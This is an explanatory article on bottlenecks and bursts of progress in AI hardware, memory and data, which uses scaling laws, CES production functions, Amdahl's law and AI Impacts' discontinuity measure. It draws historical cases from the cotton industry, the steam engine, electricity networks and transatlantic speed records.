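# Bottlenecks and discontinuous progress in AI hardware, memory and training data

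## Basic terms for bottlenecks, stalls and bursts

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several inputs, chiefly computer chips, memory that can feed those chips quickly enough, and data for the systems to learn from. These inputs improve at different speeds. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little or not at all. Overall progress might stall during such a shortage and leap ahead once it ends, or it might continue with hardly any visible change.

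Computer memory is a simple example of a bottleneck. *Hitting the Memory Wall* (Wulf and McKee, 1995) used estimates that in the early 1990s processors were getting about 80% faster each year and main memory about 7% faster. The paper considers a program in which every fifth instruction refers to memory. Once an average reference takes longer than five instructions, the processor has to wait for memory, and a faster processor would not speed up the program. Under the paper's assumptions, an average reference would take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

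Two chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, show what happens when memory improves and the processor stays the same. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory that moves 3.35 terabytes a second. Its successor, the H200, has 141 gigabytes and moves 4.8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 with one of Meta's Llama models, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. That figure is a best case from an investment firm's blog, but a gain of any size from memory alone means that some of the H100's arithmetic capacity was idle.

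### What an AI developer combines

The central piece of equipment is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside its processor. Each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Accelerators without electricity "just sit in warehouses", according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. Developers also need data, mostly text so far, and algorithms, the methods that researchers must find for turning computation and data into a working system. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several leading laboratories worried in the spring of 2026 that they had failed to secure enough energy, chips or data-centre leases. A developer who lacks any one of these inputs cannot make full use of the rest.

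Developers use this equipment to train models and to run them. In training, a program works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a request. Every answer requires new computation, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains.

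A shortage can affect one of these activities but not the other. Too little text limits training, but a company can still run a model it already has. Slow memory affects running most, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and the chip must fetch data from memory for each piece. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies memory, more than arithmetic, as the main limit on language-model hardware.

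Researchers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures how much work a training run took, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. They count text in tokens, each of which is often a word or part of one. Data, model size and computation typically have to grow together, according to Our World in Data, and a scaling law makes that statement precise. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computation spent on it. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives a common version, which follows Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

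$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments.

The formula shows how a bottleneck can form. In an invented example, both exponents are one third, the model-size term adds 0.1 to the loss, and the data term adds 0.3. Using eight times as many parameters halves the model-size term and lowers the loss by 0.05, while using eight times as much data halves the data term and lowers the loss by 0.15. If only the model grows, the 0.3 from scarce data remains, no matter how large the model gets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a model data-limited, and adds that the aim of efficient training is to stay near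 the point where neither a shortage of parameters nor a shortage of data dominates. The textbook also treats scaling laws as local fits whose slopes can differ between settings.

Bottlenecks therefore vary in severity. In Wulf and McKee's account, a faster processor eventually brings no improvement, while in the scaling law a larger model always brings some, though less and less.

### Shortage without a stall, and potential without a use

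Relief is an increase in the scarce input, or a method that needs less of it. A stall is a period in which progress falls clearly below its earlier trend, and a burst is a period after relief in which progress is faster than the trend.

A bottleneck does not have to produce a stall. Some input is always in shortest supply, but output can grow steadily if the supply of that input does. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the most binding constraint on the production of AI chips in late 2025. Buyers could not get as many chips as they wanted. Yet Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

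An overhang is unused potential that builds up when one input keeps improving while another factor holds progress back, and it makes a burst possible. In the memory example, the overhang is the processor speed that nobody can use yet. Writers on AI use the word in several other senses, and the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding it or defining it each time. The post's preferred definition is a situation in which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. In LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, the missing factor is an algorithm that can use existing computers far more efficiently than before.

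These senses lead to different forecasts. An overhang of money not yet spent on training ends when a company decides to spend it. If the missing piece is an algorithm, its timing is much harder to predict, and nobody can measure the size of the overhang beforehand.

In its widest sense, "overhang" applies to whole industries. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the rapid growth of AI after 2022 to resources that other activities had already built up. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and vast quantities of text already existed in digital form. AI companies could draw on both. By 2026 this surplus was giving way to a shortage, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

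### Three outcomes after relief

People who predict a burst may expect quite different futures. A hypothetical machine illustrates the difference. It completes 100 tasks an hour in 2010, and its hourly output rises by 10 each year as processors improve, reaching 150 in 2015. Then memory becomes the bottleneck, and output stays at 150 until better memory arrives in 2020. Without the stall, output would have reached 200 by 2020.

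| Tasks per hour | Return to the old trend | One-step jump | Lasting rise in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2019 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2020 | 200 | 350 | 200 |
| 2025 | 250 | 400 | 350 |
| 2030 | 300 | 450 | 500 |

In a return to the old trend, the new memory only lets the machine use the processor speed that built up during the stall. Output rises by a third in one year, but by 2025 the machine is where it would have been without the stall. A one-step jump puts the machine well above the old trend, and it keeps that lead while continuing to gain 10 tasks a year. With a lasting rise in the growth rate, the machine gains 30 tasks a year from 2020 onward, and from 2028 it is ahead of the machine with the one-step jump.

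An observer in 2020 could not tell whether output had returned to the old trend or started growing faster, because output is 200 in both cases. The two cases differ only in later years. Output could also resume growing by 10 a year from 150 and never return to the old trend.

Wulf and McKee wrote that every remedy they knew of offered a "one-time boost" that would delay the memory wall but leave processor speed growing faster than memory speed. A lasting solution would have been a memory technology whose speed kept pace with processors. They also admitted that their prediction was probably wrong, since earlier forecasts that computer performance would stop improving had all relied on assumptions that later inventions overturned.

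### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A rise from 150 to 350 may be sensational in one technology and routine in another. AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, therefore measures an advance against the earlier pace of its own field. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. The researcher first chooses a stretch of past data and calculates its average rate of progress. The next step is to work out how many years of progress at that rate the new advance represents, and then to subtract the years that actually passed since the last data point:

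$$\text{discontinuity in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses growth rates instead. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a definite departure from it. It chose its historical cases because they looked promising, and ten events among them were both large and robust.

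The invented machine's jump from 150 to 350 is worth 20 years of progress at 10 tasks a year. Five years have passed since the last improvement, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 15 years. The return to 200 is worth five years of progress in five years, so its discontinuity is zero. A stall followed by a burst can therefore leave no discontinuity. AI Impacts says explicitly that if a century passes without progress and all the expected progress then arrives at once, this does not count as a discontinuity.

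Growth can also speed up without any single year reaching the ten-year threshold. The machine that gains 30 tasks in 2021 makes three years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of only two years, and no later year reaches the threshold either. Yet by 2025 the machine has reached 350, a level the old trend would not have reached until 2035. AI Impacts therefore also records changes in the growth rate, such as the increase in the growth of airspeed records after 1956, from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

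The ten-year threshold is very hard to meet in a fast-moving field. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to about 9,500-fold over ten years. A burst in AI could double or triple the usual pace for several years, with large practical effects, and still fall far short of a discontinuity.

### How the trend and the metric change the answer

The 15-year result for the invented machine depends on treating the years of flat output as a gap between two records. Suppose a researcher instead enters 150 for every year up to 2019 and averages over the whole period since 2010. The earlier rate is then 50 tasks in nine years, or about 5.6 a year, and only one year separates the last data point from the new one. The same jump to 350 is now a discontinuity of 35 years. Even merely returning to 200 would count as eight years, close to the threshold.

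The size of a discontinuity also depends on the shape of the trend. If only the figures for 2010 and 2015 survive, they fit a straight line of 10 tasks a year and exponential growth of about 8.4% a year equally well. Under exponential growth, the jump to 350 represents a little over ten years of progress in five years. That puts it only about five years ahead of the trend, which is too small to count as a discontinuity.

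AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgement, leaning toward exponentials in ambiguous cases. The choice can change the result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships under its usual linear or exponential trends, but none under a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

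The same problem arises with AI data over much shorter periods. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did during a surge in 2023. This looks like a slowdown if 2023 is taken as the normal pace, but like steady growth if the comparison starts in 2024.

The choice of metric can matter just as much. If the hypothetical machine with the new memory does 350 tasks an hour but costs 75% more than its predecessor, it does only 200 tasks an hour for the old price. There is then a 15-year discontinuity in output but none in output per dollar. Nuclear weapons are a historical example. AI Impacts puts their discontinuity in explosive energy per unit of weight at roughly 7,000 years, but found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak. A user who pays by the task would have good reason to prefer output per dollar as the metric,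 and an engineer with room for only one machine would have good reason to prefer output.

The traditional metric for AI hardware is FLOP per second, which ignores memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* presents an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The abilities of the models themselves can be measured with combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number.

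Combining many results can hide abrupt changes in individual ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examined more than 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on individual tokens fell in steps, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Because these steps happened at different times, the average loss fell smoothly.

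## When relieving a shortage produces a burst

Whether ending a shortage produces a burst depends largely on how well other inputs could replace the scarce one. If nothing could replace it, output stood still during the shortage, and the other inputs that built up in the meantime all become useful at once when it ends. The burst is smaller if other inputs could mostly replace the scarce one, because output kept growing during the shortage. Economists have standard formulas for calculating the size of the burst in each case.

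### Fixed proportions and partial substitution

The simplest formula applies when a product needs its inputs in a fixed ratio. A bicycle takes one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with 100 frames and 60 wheels can build 30 bicycles. Another 100 frames would not help it build one more. If X and Y are the amounts of two inputs, each measured in the quantity that one unit of output requires, then output Q is the smaller of the two:

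$$Q = \min(X, Y)$$

Economists call this a Leontief function. Much production is more flexible. A furniture maker who cannot find enough carpenters can buy more machinery, although each extra machine replaces less carpentry than the one before. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, covers such cases:

$$Q = \left[a\,X^{\rho} + (1-a)\,Y^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

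Here X and Y are multiples of each input's starting level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, expresses how much X matters compared with Y, and is 0.5 when the weights are equal. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, producers raise the ratio of X to Y by about 0.5% when the price of Y rises 1% relative to X. The exponent ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in the form the formula needs.

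As σ approaches zero, the CES function approaches the minimum of its two inputs. At σ = 1, the exponent 1/ρ is undefined, so economists use the limiting form, X^a · Y^(1 − a). They call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this function to AI research, with computation and cognitive labour as the inputs.

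An example shows how much the elasticity matters. Suppose X doubles every year for three years, from 1 to 8, while Y stays at 1 until the end of the third year, when it jumps to 8. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Just before the jump, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5625, so output is 1/0.5625, or about 1.78. Just after the jump, output is 8, which is 4.5 times as high.

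| Elasticity | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3, before relief | Year 3, after relief | Final jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 8 | 4.5-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 8 | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 3.66 | 8 | 2.2-fold |

Whatever the elasticity, output ends at 8, the level it would have reached if both inputs had doubled every year. Relieving the shortage in this example therefore only returns output to its old trend. The elasticity determines how much of the catching up happens in the final jump. When the elasticity is 2, output grows by 46 to 63% a year during the shortage, and the final jump is barely larger than an ordinary year's doubling. Someone who saw only output might not notice the shortage.

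The weights matter too. If Y has a weight of only 0.1 and the elasticity is 0.5, output reaches 4.7 before relief and the jump shrinks to 1.7-fold. At an elasticity of zero, where proportions are fixed, the jump remains 8-fold whatever the weights are. A minor ingredient can therefore limit a whole industry's output, but only if hardly anything can replace it.

### How far the plentiful input can go alone

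When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling as long as Y stays scarce. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output cannot exceed 2 while Y is 1, however large X becomes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks that limit production in this way "weak links". Their simplest version of the formula has no weights, so output lies below the scarcest input instead of somewhat above it. This changes only the units of output, so the jump in the example is 4.5-fold in either version.

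The ceiling rises steeply with the elasticity. With equal weights, it is 1.26 at an elasticity of 0.25, 2 at 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A ceiling of 512 matters for forecasts of unlimited growth but hardly affects a three-year shortage. When X is 8 and Y is 1, output is 2.66 at an elasticity of 0.9 and 2.83 at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling. For capital and labour, Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young (2025) of about 0.4 to 0.5, which would make the ceiling low.

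People can also raise the ceiling by finding methods that need less of the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for research in which AI performs a share α of the tasks and people perform the rest:

$$\bar{R}(\alpha) = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here R̄ is the most research that the economy could produce with unlimited effective computation, L is the amount of human labour, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 4L if AI performs half the tasks, 100L if it performs 90% and 10,000L if it performs 99%. The ceiling rises this fast because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Since more computation cannot raise the ceiling but automating another task can, progress then depends on how much research it takes to automate that task. In the paper's model, automation accelerates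 progress if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the ceiling. If the ceiling rises by less, growth slows, because the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

Jones and Tonetti found a similar pattern in past data for American private business. They calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any further tasks. By 2023, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) would have been lost. The estimate is shaky because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks machines had taken over. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

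The CES function assumes that the elasticity never changes, which is a weakness when a shortage lasts a long time. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), a critique of models used in climate economics, objects that substitution tends to become easier as an alternative technology spreads. A shortage gives people a reason to develop such alternatives. If the elasticity in the example rises from 0 to 1 over the three years, output climbs from 1 to 2.8 before Y improves, and the final jump is 2.8-fold instead of 8-fold. A long shortage may therefore produce a smaller burst than its initial elasticity would suggest.

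### Slow relief, idle inputs and further shortages

The jump in the example also requires Y to rise from 1 to 8 at once, but new factories, mines or power stations usually add supply over several years. Suppose instead that the inputs are used in fixed proportions and that after the third year Y grows fourfold a year while X continues to double. Over the next three years, Y is 4, 16 and 64, and X is 16, 32 and 64. Output follows Y, so it grows fourfold a year for three years rather than jumping at once. The two inputs are then equal, and X again limits growth to a doubling each year.

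The length of such a burst depends on the size of the gap and on how much faster the scarce input grows than the plentiful one. If Y grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes more than nine years to catch up with X. If Y only doubles each year, it never catches up. Output then returns to its old growth rate but remains at one eighth of the level it would have had without the shortage.

In real industries, growth rates can change. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 technological trends that AI Impacts studied had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the trends were not a random sample. If the pattern is real, a large advance is often the beginning of faster growth, which a model with fixed growth rates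 cannot show.

The example also assumes that X keeps doubling even though nobody can use the extra supply. If the makers of X had stopped increasing supply after the first year, X would have been at 2 when the shortage of Y ended. With fixed proportions, Y's jump to 8 would then only have doubled output. If X had not grown at all, the jump would not have changed output.

A third input can limit the burst in the same way. Suppose production also requires an input Z, which is at 2 when Y jumps to 8. Under fixed proportions, output rises from 1 to 2 and can then grow only as fast as Z. If Z later jumps to 8, output rises fourfold, so the larger burst comes from relieving the second shortage. Easier substitution weakens this effect only slightly. With three equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, Y's jump raises output 2.2-fold, compared with 4.5-fold for two inputs.

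### Amdahl's law

The same limit exists inside a single computation. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program can help only to the extent that the program spends time on that part. In the formula that now carries his name, p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole program becomes:

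$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run, spending 90 on arithmetic and 10 on reading data. A processor that does arithmetic 100 times as fast shortens the run to 10.9 seconds. Even if arithmetic took no time, the run would still take 10 seconds.

The better processor creates an overhang, a further potential gain in speed that depends on faster data reading. On the original machine, reading ten times as fast would shorten the run from 100 to 91 seconds, making the program about 10% faster. Once the arithmetic takes only 0.9 seconds, the same improvement shortens the run from 10.9 to 1.9 seconds and makes the program 5.7 times as fast.

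Amdahl's formula is the CES function with an elasticity of 0.5, with p as the weight of the faster part. If p is 0.5 and s is 8, it gives 1.78, the same as in the earlier example. Some substitution is possible even though arithmetic cannot replace the reading of data, because the program performs its steps one after another and time saved on one step is available for the other. If a machine can read the next batch of data while it is still calculating with the last one, the slower activity determines the overall speed, and the right formula is the minimum.

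*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of gross domestic product, and the paper concludes that infinite software would make people just 2% richer. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer, since 1 divided by 0.98 is about 1.02. The result depends on the elasticity: raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 in the CES function increases the gain to about 8%, which is still small for an infinite supply.

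According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones also notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. He adds that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence that computing power was not the only essential input, though it doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without the added computing power.

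In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's pessimism, arguing that people with a faster machine often choose a larger problem. Suppose the owner of the faster processor gives the program 100 times as much arithmetic, with no additional data to read. The run takes 100 seconds again, but it accomplishes about 90 times as much work. Reading data ten times as fast would now save only 9 of the 100 seconds. Because the user has found work that avoids the bottleneck, progress barely stalls, and relieving the bottleneck produces little burst.

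*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends Amdahl's law to people who work with AI. The novel part of a task, which still requires human effort, takes the place of the slow step in a program. How much AI speeds up the work therefore depends partly on whether people use it to finish the same projects sooner or to take on larger projects with more routine work.

### From more computation to better performance

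So far output has meant a quantity, such as calculations per second. For AI, the more interesting result is often the quality of a model, which responds much less strongly to added computation. Suppose, for illustration, that error falls as a power of training computation, with an exponent of 0.05. An eightfold burst in computation would then multiply the error by 8 to the power −0.05, or 0.90, a reduction of only about 10%. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computation.

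If part of the error would remain even with unlimited resources, as in the usual scaling law, total error falls by even less. When that part is half of the total, the 10% reduction in the other half lowers total error by 5%.

A burst that is small in this sense can still be large compared with the usual pace. In the example, computation doubles in a normal year and lowers the error by 3.4%, so the eightfold jump delivers three years of improvement at once. Noise in the measurements could easily hide either the burst or the stall before it, since each lost year means only that the error fails to drop by 3.4%.

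A threshold of usefulness does the opposite and turns steady progress into a visible jump. If both inputs double every year with no shortage, but customers have no use for the product until output reaches 4, useful output is zero at the start and after the first year, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. Aeroplanes, for example, gained speed for years but, as Grace explains, could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles.

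A sudden success is therefore weak evidence that a shortage has just ended. Measurements from before the product became useful can help tell the two cases apart. If range or output was already rising steadily, there was no stall to relieve. These measurements can also help predict a jump. Grace argues that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump in delivery speed that came with intercontinental missiles.

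### Conditions for a burst

A large burst in output requires four conditions at the same time:

- The scarce input has poor substitutes.
- The other inputs keep growing during the stall.
- Relief is quick compared with the growth of those other inputs.
- No second shortage lies close behind the first.

The burst shrinks quickly when several of its conditions are only partly met. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 instead of zero and X has reached only 4 when Y jumps from 1 to 4. Output rises 2.5-fold, from 1.6 to 4, which is only a little more than the doubling of a normal year, even though relief was immediate and no third input interfered.

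A severe shortage also tends to make a burst less likely when it ends. High prices for the scarce input reward anyone who finds a substitute, and the makers of the plentiful input lose customers and have less reason to improve it. They are more likely to keep improving it if they can sell to another industry, as the makers of graphics chips could while video game sales paid for most of their production.

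It is especially hard to tell in advance that no second shortage will follow, because a limit that does not yet bind barely shows up in output data. Where many weak links lie close together, relieving them can produce a long acceleration without a single burst. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation removes such links one after another. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of American business. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes eventually explode around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

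## Historical bottlenecks and what followed their relief

In the British cotton industry during the Industrial Revolution, relieving each bottleneck moved the shortage to another stage of production. To make cloth, spinners twist fibre into yarn and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver pass thread across the loom faster. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) summarises the chain of imbalances that historians have often described after this invention. Faster weaving made yarn scarce, spinning machines then made it plentiful, and weaving became the slow step until Edmund Cartwright's power loom mechanised it as well.

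The decisive spinning machines were James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, both from the 1760s. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, dates commercially viable designs to the 1770s and the expansion of factory spinning to the 1780s. Cheap yarn then created a huge demand for weavers. Their number grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792, or about 8% a year, and then to 240,000 in 1820, or 3.4% a year.

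The number of weavers is also a rough guide to output, because hand weaving did not become much faster in this period. Allen estimates that a good weaver working full time made about 3,060 yards of a standard cloth a year. At that rate, the weavers of 1780 could have made 113 million yards and those of 1820 about 735 million. These totals are only illustrative, since many weavers were slower and some made coarser cloth, but an increase of roughly six and a half times in forty years is plausible.

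Weaving was the bottleneck for most of those forty years, but the output of cloth did not stall. A hand loom was cheap and stood in the weaver's cottage, so the industry could expand weaving by drawing in more people. It had to pay more to attract them. A weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage in 1768, but much more than a labourer for some twenty years from the late 1790s.

Those high wages are central to Allen's explanation of the power loom. Cartwright had patented his first version in 1785, but early power looms were too crude to compete with cheap labour. Once weavers became expensive, even an imperfect machine could pay for itself, so inventors had less development work to do. Power looms wove about 5% of cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% around 1845. Hand weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s. Weaving expanded over a long period without a single jump, because employers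 could hire more weavers during the shortage and the machines took decades to spread.

Allen disagrees with the traditional account about how the sequence began. He traces the scarcity of spinners to the growth of the wool industry in the seventeenth century, which raised the wages of the women who spun yarn at home. By the end of that century, their wages were high enough to make spinning machines worth inventing. The gap of about thirty years between Kay's patent and the spinning jenny gives his version some support, but weavers adopted the shuttle slowly, so it may still have contributed.

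The supply of raw cotton might have become the next limit, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, is reputed to have prevented this. Gins had already been improving quickly, but AI Impacts estimates, from poor data, that Whitney's put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend. Even so, Grace reports that American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, so if cleaning cotton was a bottleneck, relieving it had no visible effect on total production.

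### How imbalances direct invention

Cotton is one of several cases that Rosenberg uses to explain why inventors work on some problems and neglect others. Economists had usually explained this by prices, arguing that expensive labour leads to labour-saving machines. Rosenberg cites the theoretical objection that a firm in a competitive market gains as much from saving a pound on materials as from saving a pound on wages, so high wages alone give it no reason to prefer labour-saving inventions. And since firms always want lower costs, this desire cannot explain why a particular invention came when it did.

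He answers that a complex production process draws engineers' attention to its weakest part. When one component improves, they can see that another now prevents them from using the improvement fully. He calls the resulting chains of problems and solutions "compulsive sequences". American bicycle makers in the 1890s, for example, adopted a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than ordinary drills could bore the inside. They could not get the full benefit until they introduced a drill with a channel for oil, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the metal chips.

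High-speed steel created a larger imbalance between cutting tools and the machines that drove them. Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited cutting tools made of this alloy in Paris in 1900. The tools could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so workshops could not use the new tools at full speed. Over the following decade, manufacturers redesigned the frames, transmissions and controls of their machines to handle the new tools.

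The steam engine's bottleneck took longer to relieve. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but it needed a piston that fitted its cylinder closely, and nobody could bore a cylinder accurately enough. For his first engine, Watt had a tin cylinder hammered into shape against a block of wood, and he packed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. John Wilkinson's boring mill solved the problem in the mid-1770s. According to Rosenberg, the engine became commercially practical when that mill came into use.

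Wages and technical imbalances can both prompt invention. In cotton, the imbalance between yarn and weaving raised weavers' wages, which rewarded the inventors of power looms. The bicycle hub is a better test of Rosenberg's claim, because both operations took place in the same workshop and no change in wages is needed to explain why engineers turned to the drill. If he is right, a shortage that engineers can see attracts the effort that ends it, so overhangs rarely grow very large. But his examples are all imbalances that somebody eventually corrected, so they are little help in judging how often imbalances persist. Rosenberg himself writes that historical examples prove nothing on their own.

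In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for any component that holds back the growth of a large technical system. The term comes from military writing, where a salient is a stretch of front line that bulges toward the enemy and a reverse salient is a stretch that has fallen behind the general advance. A reverse salient resembles a bottleneck, but the comparison with a front line emphasises that all parts of the system are moving and that the one furthest behind can change from year to year.

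Hughes's best-known example is Thomas Edison's electricity network of the 1880s. Edison's company supplied direct current at low voltage, which required so much copper that a power station could serve only customers within about a mile. A higher voltage would have solved the problem because it delivers the same power with less current, and the loss in a wire rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the loss falls to a hundredth. But engineers at the time had no practical way to change the voltage of direct current, whereas a simple transformer could change the voltage of alternating current. The relief therefore came from a rival system, which Hughes argued is typical when engineers cannot correct a reverse salient within the existing design.

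### Speed without enough range

A fast vehicle could not shorten the Atlantic crossing unless it had the range to complete it. Passenger liners had held the speed record for decades. They took about eight or nine days by the 1860s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*, and the liner Mauretania took four and a half days in 1907. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in around 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this increase as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

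Grace attributes the size of the jump to the limited range of early aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners' trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, so the first ocean crossing by air reflected sixteen years of gains in speed at once.

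Range was a bottleneck with no substitute, since a faster aeroplane still could not cross without enough fuel. Aeroplanes kept getting faster before any had the range to cross, because they had other uses, above all in the First World War, and Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber. The *Daily Mail* had suspended its prize for the crossing during the war, and the prize drew several crews to try as soon as peace returned. The war may therefore have delayed the crossing by a few years and made the jump slightly larger.

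The 80-knot gain equalled 351 years of earlier progress partly because liners had been improving by only about a fifth of a knot a year. After the jump in 1919, the record also kept rising much faster than before. An SR-71 spy plane crossed at 1,569 knots in 1974, so the average gain since Alcock and Brown was about 27 knots a year, more than a hundred times the liners' pace. Ordinary travellers had to wait until 1939, when airlines started regular aeroplane services across the Atlantic.

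Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern. Aeroplanes had held the speed record for carrying a weapon across the ocean since 1919, and the last one in AI Impacts' series is the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 missile made its first successful test flight in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) puts its speed at roughly 10,000 knots, a discontinuity of about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. By Grace's figures, the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

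For a missile, range and speed are connected by physics. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it can travel far only if it starts fast. On a flat Earth without air resistance, a launch at 45 degrees carries it a distance R when its horizontal speed is:

$$v_{\text{horizontal}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a range of 1,600 miles, the formula gives about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic therefore had to be at least twenty times as fast as the Constellation, so the finding of a large discontinuity is fairly secure even though the R-7's actual speed is uncertain. AI Impacts calculates that a missile slower than 2,314 knots would have produced a discontinuity of less than a hundred years, but at that speed it would have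 travelled less than 300 kilometres.

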